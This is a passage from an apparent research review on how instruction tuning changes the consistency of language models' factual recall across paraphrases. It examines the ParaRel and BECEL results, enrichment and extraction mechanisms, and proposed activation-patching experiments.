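The third behavioural test used BECEL, a benchmark for consistency in classification. Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four tasks. In two, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the third, it judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in the fourth, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They then reworded the inputs, which should leave the model's classification unchanged, or negated them, which should change it.

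Averaged over the four tasks, every tuned model was at least slightly more consistent than LLaMA. LLaMA kept its classification after a paraphrase in 84.7 percent of cases, compared with 84.8 to 89.4 percent for the tuned models. It changed its classification after a negation in 42.3 percent of cases, compared with 42.8 to 51.9 percent for the tuned models.

The averages don't show a loss on the word-meaning task, where nine of the ten tuned models were less consistent under paraphrase than LLaMA, which scored 90.0 percent. BECEL is also weak evidence about factual recall, because the models classify text they are given, after extra training on the task. Flan V2 did best under paraphrase on BECEL but gained only slightly on ParaRel, so consistency on one kind of task is a poor guide to consistency on another.

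### Distances between paraphrase representations

Before testing the models' answers, Fierro and colleagues examined whether tuning brings the internal representations of paraphrases closer together. They represented each text by the hidden state of its last token after the final layer. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The measure is a gap:

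gap = average similarity of paraphrases − average similarity of texts with different meanings

The subtraction is necessary because some models place all their vectors close together, whatever the texts mean. A larger gap means the model separates paraphrases from other texts more clearly.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7b | Ten tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC (pairs of similar sentences) | 0.010 | 0.014 to 0.045 |
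| TaPaCo (sets of everyday paraphrases) | 0.140 | 0.108 to 0.308 |
| ParaRel (factual statements without the object) | 0.474 | 0.513 to 0.629 |

Fierro and colleagues report that tuned models have larger gaps on all the datasets, but TaPaCo has two exceptions. ShareGPT scored 0.108, below the base model, and GPT4-Alpaca matched the base model at 0.140.

Models with a larger gap were also not reliably more consistent. CoT had the second-largest gap on ParaRel but the same consistency as LLaMA. ShareGPT had the smallest gap of the ten tuned models but a clear gain in consistency. The published figures give a correlation of only about 0.1 between gap and consistency across the ten. In the Falcon pair, the ParaRel gap rose from 0.017 to 0.027 while consistency fell by four points. Closer representations of paraphrases are therefore not enough to explain consistent answers.

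### The base and tuned models received different prompts

For ParaRel, each kind of model received prompts in a style that suits it. The base model received the bare statement, or the statement after "Everyone knows that" or "It is widely known that". The tuned models received a chat-style request, such as one to complete the sentence in as few words as possible.

Asking for a short answer could raise consistency without changing recall. A base model can continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "a", before describing a farm or a small town. If it does this with some wordings and not others, its consistency falls. A model told to be brief may be more likely to name the place at once. LLaMA's scores also varied more between prompts than the tuned models' scores, so a different choice of prompts might have changed the size of the gains.

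This problem affects comparisons with the base model but not among the ten tuned models, which all received the same prompts. Consistency among the tuned models varied by 4.3 points, more than the largest gain over LLaMA. The choice of tuning data therefore made a difference that the prompts cannot explain.

Giving both kinds of model the same prompt removes one confound, but results from a single prompt may still be misleading about what training did. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their final versions on a different task, judging who wrote a text. It gave both the same plain prompt and used a score called d′, which is zero when a model cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. Both models gave varied answers in only three comparisons, and further training lowered d′ in all three, by 0.45 to 0.95. But the effect of training depended heavily on the prompt. Moving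 the question to the start changed the measured effect by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43. Training lowered d′ under all three prompts in only 8 of 18 comparisons.

### Newer models

The LLaMA, T5 and Falcon models are now several years old, but the largest later comparison supports Fierro and colleagues' general conclusion. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models, including more than a dozen pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families. They gave both models in each pair the same five prompt templates, which differed in details such as capital letters and separators.

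Their measure looks at how combinations of words contribute to the score of the right answer. They mask some of the words in a question and observe how the score changes. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the score with only the named words visible. The same idea extends to larger groups of words. If a change of template moves an interaction from a to b, its instability is |a − b| divided by the average of |a| and |b|. This is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction reverses its sign.

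One of their examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, an instability of about 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, an instability of 2.

Almost all the tuned models had lower average instability than their base models. This also held when Qin and colleagues used open-ended tasks with paraphrased prompts. Instability fell mainly in interactions among few words, and interactions among many words remained nearly as unstable as before. Across the 50 models, those with lower instability tended to give more consistent answers, but most of the important interactions were unstable even when a model's answer stayed the same.

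Giving a model one solved example also reduced instability substantially. Qin and colleagues suggest that the example makes the task clear, and that tuning works similarly, by helping the model better understand what the template is for. If they are right, tuned models are more consistent partly because they recognise the task, which a base model can also do with a suitable prompt.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They tuned five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three instruction datasets and measured sensitivity to misspellings, rewordings and changes of format with an index called POSIX. The conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. Conventional tuning made Llama-3-8B more sensitive with all three datasets. One of these was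 a cleaned version of Alpaca, the dataset that produced one of the larger ParaRel gains in the LLaMA study.

Their explanation concerns what the training rewards. The training loss has the form

loss = λp × (loss on the prompt's tokens) + λr × (loss on the response's tokens)

apart from a rescaling for length. Conventional instruction tuning sets λp to 0 and λr to 1, so it rewards the model only for predicting the response. Chatterjee and colleagues tried other weights and found that the conventional setting gave the lowest sensitivity in only 1 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. They suspect that full weight on the response leads a model to overfit to common response patterns. A dataset with varied phrasings may therefore have different effects depending on how the training uses it.

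Several differences between these two studies could explain their disagreement. Qin and colleagues tested finished models released by developers, many of which had gone through more stages of training than one round of instruction tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned models themselves on 1,000 to 150,000 examples. The studies also measure sensitivity differently. Neither isolates the recall of facts stored in the weights.

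A model can become less sensitive to an instruction's wording even when every fine-tuning example uses the same instruction. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrases of the instruction. Sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of performance across the paraphrases, fell by 54 to 71 percent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to begin with, and its sensitivity did not reliably change.

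Choi also found that the result can depend on how researchers collect the answers. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after fine-tuning when it wrote its answers freely. The increase did not appear when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8 percent of the time, so invalid answers cannot explain the difference.

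Recent work therefore suggests that tuned models tend to be less sensitive to wording, but there are enough exceptions that one cannot assume this of a particular model. The ParaRel results from 2024 remain the more direct evidence on factual consistency.

### The "instruction tax" on recall

A tuned model can be more consistent than its base model and still recall fewer facts. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) found large losses of recall in some tuned models. They asked each model for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, in several wordings, and sampled 8 to 12 answers. An answer counted as right if it was within 5 percent of the true figure. The voted accuracy is the share of places for which the most frequent answer was right:

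| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat prompt | Tuned, completion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.720 | 0.370 | 0.320 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.660 |

A completion prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "The area of X is". Giving completion prompts to the tuned models addresses the confound in the LLaMA study, because both versions of a model then receive the same kind of text. Gemma-3-27B did no better with these prompts than in chat, so the loss is not just due to the chat format. Gemma-2-27B, a model of the same size from the previous generation, lost only 0.080. Instruction tuning alone is therefore not enough to cause a large loss, and the details of the tuning must matter.

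Khalil and Mourad report each model's score for its best wording, so these figures do not measure consistency. They chose that wording using the same 100 places on which they scored the model, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The ten tuned LLaMA models showed no comparable loss of accuracy.

### Missing answers and outvoted answers

Khalil and Mourad also calculated a ceiling, the share of places for which at least one sampled answer was right. Suppose a lake covers 500 square kilometres and a model gives ten answers. If three are 500 and five are 700, the lake counts toward the ceiling but not toward voted accuracy, because 700 wins the vote. If none is close to 500, the lake counts toward neither.

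In Gemma-3-27B, the ceiling fell from 0.95 in the base model to 0.69 in the tuned one, almost as much as voted accuracy. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.47. For most of the places these two models no longer got right after tuning, the right answer was missing from every sample. The ceiling fell much less in Gemma-2-27B (0.82 to 0.77) and Mistral-Nemo (0.90 to 0.87). Khalil and Mourad conclude that when tuning lowers accuracy a lot, it removes right answers from the samples, and when it lowers accuracy a little, it mainly makes the model choose badly among the sampled answers. The claim about small losses is less certain, since a change of 0.03 to 0.05 is only three to five places.

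They also write that the tuned Gemma-3-27B "forgot facts it learned", which goes beyond the evidence. An answer can be missing from a small sample and still have some probability. If the model gives the right area 5 percent of the time, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten independent samples all miss it. Tuning may also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which would make its samples less varied and lower the ceiling even if the weights still held the fact.

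Khalil and Mourad attribute the lower ceilings to the matched completion prompt in their discussion, but label them as chat results in their table. Even an answer that never appears in the output may be recoverable from inside the model. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, used a linear map to recover capitals that GPT-J had failed to state after a misleading prompt. To show that tuning had erased a fact, researchers would need to look for it in the hidden states and test many more prompts.

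The loss was smaller in a broader test. Khalil and Mourad built a system for a competition in which models list every object for a given subject and relation, across six relations. They scored it from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missing and extra objects. When they changed only the weights, the tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B each scored 0.085 lower than the base versions. Mistral-Nemo lost 0.016, and Gemma-2-27B lost nothing.

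The loss also seems to depend on the kind of fact. Khalil and Mourad compared their best chat system for the tuned Gemma-3-27B with their completion system for the base model. The base model led by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on venue capacities, but by only 0.012 on which countries share a border. The two systems used different prompts and methods for choosing answers, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of tuning.

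## Which step of recall explains the change in consistency?

To find the cause of the consistency gains, Fierro and colleagues measured subject enrichment, relation handling and attribute extraction inside LLaMA-7b and its ten tuned versions. They used ParaRel statements and averaged their results over three prompts per model, again with different prompts for LLaMA and the tuned models.

### Enrichment was higher in all ten tuned models

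Fierro and colleagues measured enrichment with the attributes rate, which counts words associated with the subject among the top 50 tokens projected from the subject's hidden state. They built the sets of associated words much as Geva and colleagues had, from up to 500 snippets of English Wikipedia for each of 27,341 subjects. The sets averaged 1,936 tokens.

All ten tuned models had a higher attributes rate than LLaMA. The rate peaked at about 30 percent and declined after layer 25, while Geva and colleagues had seen it approach 50 percent in two GPT models. Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference to their Wikipedia snippets and prompts, because the original token sets were not public. A rate of 30 percent is still far above chance, since 50 random tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 would score about 6 percent.

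Higher enrichment did not always come with higher consistency. The model tuned on Open Assistant data had a higher attributes rate than LLaMA but scored 80.5 on ParaRel, against LLaMA's 81.9. The CoT model also had a higher attributes rate, but its consistency was the same as LLaMA's. Fierro and colleagues concluded that enrichment alone cannot explain the changes in consistency.

### No clear improvement in the relation

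Fierro and colleagues analysed the relation in two stages. They first looked for the layers that carry most of the information about it by comparing hidden states within two kinds of prompt pair. In one kind, the prompts had the same relation but different subjects, objects and wordings, as in "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "Adriaan Pauw is originally from". In the other kind, the relation differed too.

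Both kinds of pair became less similar up to layer 3. After that, the same-relation pairs stayed roughly as similar as they were, while the different-relation pairs kept becoming less similar until layer 9. The models were evidently separating prompts by relation in these layers, so Fierro and colleagues took layers 3 to 8 to carry most of the relation information. Using a different method, Geva and colleagues had similarly found that the relation words influenced the prediction most in about the first ten layers.

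In the second stage, they compared the models within layers 3 to 8, again using the gap in similarity between paraphrases and unrelated statements. If tuning helped a model recognise that "was born in" and "is originally from" ask for the same thing, this gap should grow. On average, LLaMA's gap was about the same as that of the tuned models, and with one of the three prompts it was larger. The result was similar whether the paraphrases received the same answer or different ones.

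This is weak evidence that tuning leaves the relation step unchanged. Two paraphrases of a fact share both subject and relation, while two unrelated statements usually share neither, so the gap in similarity can't be attributed to the relation alone. Similarity is also a poor measure of how strong the relation signal is. For every wording, tuning could strengthen the signal that the prompt asks for a birthplace without making the paraphrases more similar. Lu and colleagues' recall vector raised accuracy even on English prompts, which suggests that the signal's strength can matter.

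### Extraction varies with consistency among the tuned models

For the last step, Fierro and colleagues measured the extraction rate, which is how often a layer's output ranks the model's final answer first. They then calculated its correlation with ParaRel consistency across the ten tuned models, separately for attention and MLP outputs. They list the layers where the correlation was statistically significant:

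| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.85 | – |
| 14 | 0.75 | – |
| 16 | 0.76 | – |
| 18 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 21 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 22 | – | 0.74 |
| 27 | – | 0.82 |

So the less consistent tuned models tended to have lower extraction rates. Fierro and colleagues emphasise attention, partly because MLP extraction rates were lower overall. But the MLP correlations are at least as strong as the attention correlations in every layer where both appear.

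LLaMA does not fit this pattern. Its extraction rate was among the highest of all eleven models, yet six of the tuned models were clearly more consistent. So a high extraction rate does not guarantee high consistency either.

### The two-part explanation

Fierro and colleagues conclude from these results that tuning improves subject enrichment, which makes a model more consistent unless tuning also damages extraction. They attribute the limits on LLaMA's consistency to weak enrichment, and the limits on that of tuned models such as Open Assistant to poor extraction.

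Enrichment can matter even when the subject's hidden state is the same under every wording, because it affects how easily a rewording changes the answer. The following scores are invented, and they assume that contributions from the subject and the relation words add up, as Chughtai and colleagues found:

| Added to the score of | Sweden (right) | Denmark (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3 | 2 |
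| Wording A | 1 | 1 |
| Total under wording A | 4 | 3 |
| Wording B | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total under wording B | 3.5 | 4 |

The model answers "Sweden" under wording A and "Denmark" under wording B. If better enrichment raises the subject's contribution to Sweden's score from 3 to 4, Sweden wins by 5 to 3 under wording A and by 4.5 to 4 under wording B. The model is then consistent, although the two wordings affect the scores exactly as before.

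Damage to extraction can cancel this gain. If only half of the subject's contribution reaches the last position, the improved scores of 4 and 2 fall to 2 and 1. Sweden still scores higher under wording A, by 3 to 2, but Denmark scores higher under wording B, by 3 to 2.5.

In general, the right answer wins under a given wording if

k × (s₁ − s₂) > r₂ − r₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the subject's contributions to the right answer and its rival, r₁ and r₂ are the wording's contributions, and k is the share of the subject's contribution that extraction passes on. Under wording B, r₂ − r₁ is 1.5. A model like LLaMA has good extraction but a small lead for the right answer, so the left side is 1 × 1 = 1. A model like Open Assistant has a larger lead but poor extraction, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both fail under wording B. A tuned model with the larger lead and good extraction reaches 1 × 2 = 2 and gives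 the right answer under both wordings.

So the explanation is coherent and can account for the two awkward cases. Whether it is true of these models depends on how good a proxy the attributes rate is for s₁ − s₂, and the extraction rate for k.

### The attributes rate does not measure the right answer's lead

In the worked example, enrichment helps because it raises Sweden's score more than Denmark's. If it had raised both by 1, Denmark would still score higher under wording B, by 5 to 4.5. The attributes rate cannot distinguish these cases because it counts any token associated with the subject, and a rival answer is often one of them. For example, Stockholm and Sweden are both associated with Lindgren, so a richer state might make a model more likely to name the city when the question asks for the country.

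The heads that read the subject's state may not remove this problem, because Chughtai and colleagues found that most subject heads promote the same facts whatever the relation. Additional attributes could therefore compete with the answer. The answer may also be outside the 50 tokens that the rate covers.

A higher rate may not even mean that the state contains more information about the subject. If tuning shifts the projected tokens from word fragments and punctuation towards ordinary English words, the rate would go up for any subject, because the token sets exclude very short tokens. One could check for this by scoring the state for Astrid Lindgren against the tokens associated with another person. If that score rose after tuning as much as the score against her own tokens, the gain would have little to do with Lindgren. Fierro and colleagues do not report such a control.

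Attention in layer 19 can only read what the subject's state contains when it enters that layer, so a higher attributes rate in layer 25 could not improve extraction in layers 13 to 21. The comparison between models should therefore focus on the layers before extraction.

### The two halves rest on different comparisons

The evidence about enrichment comes from comparing LLaMA with the ten tuned models, which received different prompts from LLaMA. The tuned models' prompts had at least a chat marker before the subject, which can change the subject's hidden state, so their higher attributes rate could come partly from the prompts. All ten comparisons also share the same base model and the same difference in prompt style, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would provide.

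The tuned models all received the same prompts, so comparing them with each other would avoid this problem. Fierro and colleagues do not report a correlation between attributes rate and consistency within this group, but they do report that two of its least consistent models also had higher rates than LLaMA.

Choosing prompts to suit each kind of model makes sense when comparing answers. It matters less for the attributes rate, which researchers can measure at the subject even if the model then answers poorly. They can also give tuned models plain completion prompts, as Khalil and Mourad did with four models.

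Unlike the enrichment evidence, the extraction evidence comes from models with matching prompts, but it leaves out LLaMA. It can help explain why Open Assistant is less consistent than Alpaca, but it doesn't directly explain why Alpaca is more consistent than LLaMA. Since most of the tuned models did not extract better than LLaMA, the explanation for the overall gain in consistency depends almost entirely on the enrichment evidence, which comes from models with unmatched prompts.

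### Ten models and many layers

A correlation across ten models is imprecise. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.91 for the attention correlation of 0.65 in layer 21, and 0.71 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.93 in layer 19. These intervals are too narrow if the models are not independent, and some are closely related, such as CoT and Flan V2, or Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca.

Testing many layers also produces some significant results by chance. LLaMA-7b has 32 layers, so testing attention and MLPs in each takes 64 tests, and about three would pass the 5 percent threshold if there were no real correlation. Fierro and colleagues found 13 significant correlations, all positive. That is too many to dismiss, but the results aren't independent, because neighbouring layers work on nearly the same hidden states. Dividing the threshold by 64 to correct for the number of tests leaves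 three significant results, for attention in layer 19 and MLPs in layers 19 and 20.

One model, Open Assistant, also has a large influence on the result. Its consistency is so far below the others' that it accounts for 46 percent of the variance in consistency across the ten models, so a low extraction rate in that model alone could produce much of the correlation. Recalculating the correlations without it would be an easy check.

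In the published scores for the ten tuned models, ParaRel accuracy and ParaRel consistency have a correlation of 0.75, about as high as the attention correlations in layers 14, 16 and 18. Anything that improves with general performance on these prompts would probably correlate with consistency too. Showing that extraction in particular matters would require comparing models with similar accuracy, which is hard with only ten.

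### A high extraction rate does not guarantee a stable answer

The extraction rate compares a layer's output with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose attention in layer 19 ranks "Sweden" first under wording A and "Denmark" first under wording B, and the model gives those answers. The layer's extraction rate is then 100 percent, but consistency is zero. So the correlation between the two does not follow from their definitions. A high extraction rate also does not show that attention selected the attribute the question asked for.

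The correlation may arise because both measures depend on how far the leading answer is ahead of the other candidates. An answer with a large lead is more likely to rank first in the middle layers and to stay the same when the prompt is reworded. The extraction rate would then be a symptom of stable answers rather than a cause. LLaMA's high extraction rate and lower consistency count against the simplest version of this idea, but LLaMA was tested with different prompts, so the comparison is uncertain.

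The attributes rate and the extraction rate are also related, because extraction depends on enrichment, as Geva and colleagues showed. A low extraction rate in Open Assistant could therefore come from damaged attention, or from subject states that contain many associated words but lack the attributes the questions ask for.

These problems make the explanation hard to refute with the existing data. All ten models had better enrichment, so any gain in consistency can be attributed to enrichment and any missing gain to damaged extraction. The explanation doesn't specify how low the extraction rate must fall before the gain disappears. A clear counterexample would be a tuned model with a higher attributes rate than its base model, an equally high extraction rate and no gain in consistency. The Falcon pair would be useful to check because the tuned model was less consistent than its base model,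 but Fierro and colleagues did not analyse recall in that pair.

### Later evidence points to the later steps

No one seems to have directly replicated this analysis. But several later studies examine where rewordings take effect, and they mostly point to what happens after the model has processed the subject.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, looked for the components behind inconsistency in LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They gave the model pairs of equivalent prompts and recorded the output of each attention head and MLP layer at the last position. For each component, they trained a classifier to predict from its two outputs whether the model's answers would agree. Classifiers for the early layers did no better than guessing. The accurate classifiers were concentrated in layers 11 to 32, which include all the layers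 where Fierro, Li and Søgaard found significant correlations.

This method reads only the last position, so it could not have detected a difference in the subject's state. A component whose output predicts disagreement also need not cause it. To test for an effect, Yang and colleagues changed the outputs of the best-scoring components, most of them attention heads. For each component, they calculated

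b = (average output on prompts from pairs with matching answers) − (average output on all prompts)

and added 5 × b to its output. On questions about capitals, consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and accuracy from 73.3 to 74.4 percent. On questions about sports, consistency rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. (They measured consistency as the average similarity between answers, so these figures are not comparable with ParaRel scores.)

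When Yang and colleagues changed the selected components, the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions fell from 5.4 to 4.5 points on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. It rose to 10.9 when they changed random components. Fine-tuning the model on reworded prompts raised consistency to 0.91 for capitals and 0.95 for sports, while the edit achieved less than a quarter of that gain for capitals and much less for sports. These heads have some influence on consistency, but the experiment leaves most of the effect of fine-tuning unexplained. For capitals, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy to 70.9 percent, so some of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

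Yu and colleagues examined individual cases in which rewording a question turned a right answer into a wrong one. At each layer, they compared the log-probabilities of the first tokens of the two answers. The results for the original and reworded questions were similar in the early and middle layers but diverged in the later ones, where the model came to favour the wrong answer to the reworded question. They interpret this as a late shift in preference, with early processing largely intact.

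However, a late separation does not rule out weak enrichment. The answers in the worked example would also separate late, even though a stronger subject state would have prevented the error.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and tuned models, measuring how much paraphrasing affects the part of the hidden state most closely tied to the model's prediction. The effect size, a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, reached 0.26 in the base models but no more than 0.063 in the tuned ones. This supports the view that, close to the output, tuned models respond less to wording. It does not identify which recall step produces the change, since better enrichment, a clearer relation signal and better extraction could each have this effect.

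In another case, an intervention ruled out the subject's state as the source of a failure. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied small models that had just learned new facts. Replacing the context state, the hidden state immediately before the answer, made a failing request succeed. Replacing the state at the subject had no effect. The result concerns two request forms within one model, so it does not show that enrichment is irrelevant to differences between models.

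### An experiment that would separate cause from correlation

Researchers could test the two-part explanation with cross-model activation patching, which *Weight Patching* (2026) describes. In this method, the base and tuned models receive the same prompt, and activations from the tuned model replace those in the base model's run. A difference in prompts therefore cannot explain the result.

For enrichment, the experiment could go as follows:

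1. Give LLaMA and a tuned version the same plain statement, such as "Astrid Lindgren is originally from", and save the tuned model's hidden states at the last subject position after every layer.
2. Run LLaMA on the statement again, replacing its own states at that position with the saved ones. LLaMA's attention now reads the tuned model's version of Lindgren, but LLaMA does all the other processing.
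3. Repeat this for every wording of every fact, and calculate the consistency of the answers.
4. Do the reverse, placing LLaMA's subject states in the tuned model.

If better enrichment causes the gain in consistency, giving LLaMA the tuned model's subject states should make it more consistent, and giving the tuned model LLaMA's subject states should make it less consistent. If neither model's consistency changes, something else is probably the cause.

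Open Assistant offers a sharper test. On the two-part explanation, it has good subject states and poor extraction, while LLaMA has weak subject states and good extraction. Combining the two should then give:

| Subject states from | Other processing by | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | LLaMA | 81.9 with its original prompts |
| Open Assistant | Open Assistant | 80.5 with its original prompts |
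| Open Assistant | LLaMA | Higher than both |
| LLaMA | Open Assistant | Lower than both |

Two models with similar scores should produce one combination that is better than either model and one that is worse. This would be hard to explain if enrichment had no effect on consistency. The test would require measuring the two original scores again with the shared prompt.

To test extraction, researchers could replace Open Assistant's attention weights in layers 13 to 21 with LLaMA's and let the model compute its own outputs. If tuning damaged extraction there, consistency should rise. The same replacement in layers with no significant correlation would serve as a control. Copying LLaMA's attention outputs into Open Assistant would not be very informative, because those outputs may already contain LLaMA's answer.

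A negative result would be harder to interpret. LLaMA's later layers were never trained on the tuned model's states, so a swap could cause errors unrelated to enrichment. If accuracy under each individual wording collapsed after the swap, that would suggest such errors, and the change in consistency would mean little.

Similar experiments have worked in related settings. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies factual recall by patching between a model trained on contradictory biographies and one trained on consistent biographies. It takes activations from the second model because activations for other prompts or other people would introduce unrelated differences.

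*Represented but misread* comes closer to what is missing here, because it exchanges states between base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Several base models answered poorly, even though simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from their hidden states whether a statement was true. Post-training corrected the answers. From the middle layers on, copying the states at the positions after the statement from one model to the other transferred this correction. In earlier layers, the states at the statement's own positions also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested.

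On that task, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had. If the same were true of ParaRel, the higher attributes rate would be a side effect of tuning, and the gain in consistency would come from the relation or extraction steps. But the task did not involve producing an object or comparing rewordings of a fact, so the result may not apply to ParaRel. The swap has not yet been done for LLaMA and its ten tuned versions.

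## Does instruction tuning move factual recall or reweight existing parts?

Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA with its tuned versions layer by layer. This comparison only makes sense if recall happens in roughly the same layers before and after tuning. If tuning had moved extraction from layer 19 to layer 25, a low extraction rate in layer 19 would not be a sign of damage.

Tuning could change recall in three ways, which can occur together. It could move recall to new locations, so that heads or layers that did little in the base model now supply the answer. It could keep the same components but change their strengths, for example by doubling the output of a head that moves information about a country to the last position. Or it could keep the same components but change the vectors they produce, so that "Sweden" has a new encoding that later layers have learned to use.

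### Earlier studies of circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of objects in its prompt. The prompt states where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F" and so on), and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent when every other head was fixed at its average output.

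The same 72 heads recovered 97 percent of the accuracy of a version tuned on conversations, and 88 to 89 percent for two versions tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic models had improved to 82 percent on the box task, and their circuits had grown to 175 heads, including most of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into LLaMA. The outputs of the heads that fetch the object were enough to raise LLaMA to the tuned models' accuracy. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

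Connections between components may change more than the components themselves. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. As Pythia-1.4B learned three of these tasks, the connections in its circuits changed two to three times as fast as the components. Neither study involves recall from the weights, since the box task gives the answer in the prompt and the mathematical tasks require calculation.

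### Maps of factual knowledge before and after tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked at stored facts. They compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their Instruct versions, and with versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. Each prompt contained four solved examples and then a statement to judge, such as "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is:", which the model should complete with "TRUE". Du and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and used a variant of causal tracing:

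1. Run the model on the true statement and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the false statement, replacing one hidden state with the saved state from the same layer and position.
3. Record log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)), which is high if the replacement makes the model accept the false statement.

Repeating the patching for every layer and position, and averaging over the pairs, gives a map of where the deciding information is. In both the base and tuned models, the influential states were at the subject, the object and the last position. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama and its Instruct version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. The supervised version and the Mistral models gave similar results, with one exception. On negated statements about Spanish words, the supervised Mistral model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 percent even for false statements, so patching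 could not locate anything. The set containing facts from the tuning data gave the same result as the others.

These correlations make a wholesale move of factual knowledge unlikely, but the way Du and colleagues processed the maps hides smaller changes. They divided each map's range into 20 equal intervals, set everything in the lower ten to zero, and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. If the effects in a map ran from −8 to 12, every effect below 2 would become zero. A weak component could then become much stronger during tuning without appearing on the map. Because each map is rescaled to its own range, doubling every effect would also leave the map unchanged, so the maps provide evidence of where the effects are but little evidence of how strong they are.

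Some of the agreement is also unavoidable. As in the original causal tracing, the last position has to be decisive after the final layer. In the lowest layers, only the subject's tokens can be decisive, because the two statements differ only there. Comparing unrelated models would show how much similarity to expect in any case, but Du and colleagues compared models only within a family. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would suit such a comparison, since both have 32 layers and the statements about cities have the same arrangement of tokens in both. Even within a family, the maps were not identical. The largest difference at a single point between Llama and its Instruct version was 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the set.

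The task also limits what these results show about recall. To judge "The city of Paris is in France", a model only has to recognise that the object given in the prompt fits. A ParaRel prompt tests extraction more directly because the model must produce the object itself. Two of the seven sets also involve judging which of two numbers is larger, which is a comparison rather than a stored fact about a subject. The maps could therefore match even if tuning caused large losses of recall, like those Khalil and Mourad found when they asked models to list the objects of facts (0.684 for a base model, 0.568 for its tuned version in chat).

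### Hidden states transfer from base to tuned models more easily than back

To test whether tuning changes how models encode facts, Du and colleagues repeated the patching across models. They took the hidden state for the true statement from one model and inserted it into the other model's run on the false statement. Base states almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned states often failed in the base model. They show the results as heat maps without success rates, so the size of the asymmetry is unclear.

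The tuned model's later layers can use the base model's encoding of a fact, but the tuned model's own states contain something that the base model's later layers can't use. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones alongside them. This would mean that tuning changes how facts are encoded but not where they are located.

However, a hidden state reflects the task, the earlier examples and the expected form of the answer as well as the fact. A transfer back to the base model could fail because tuning changed these other parts, even if the encoding of Paris and France stayed the same.

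The failed transfers contrast with the box-tracking study, where outputs from tuned models improved the base model. Prakash and colleagues moved the outputs of selected heads, while Du and colleagues moved whole hidden states, which may explain some of the difference. Because moving states from the tuned model to the base model often failed in Du and colleagues' study, the proposed swap of subject states between LLaMA and Open Assistant should be more reliable when LLaMA's states are placed in Open Assistant than the reverse.

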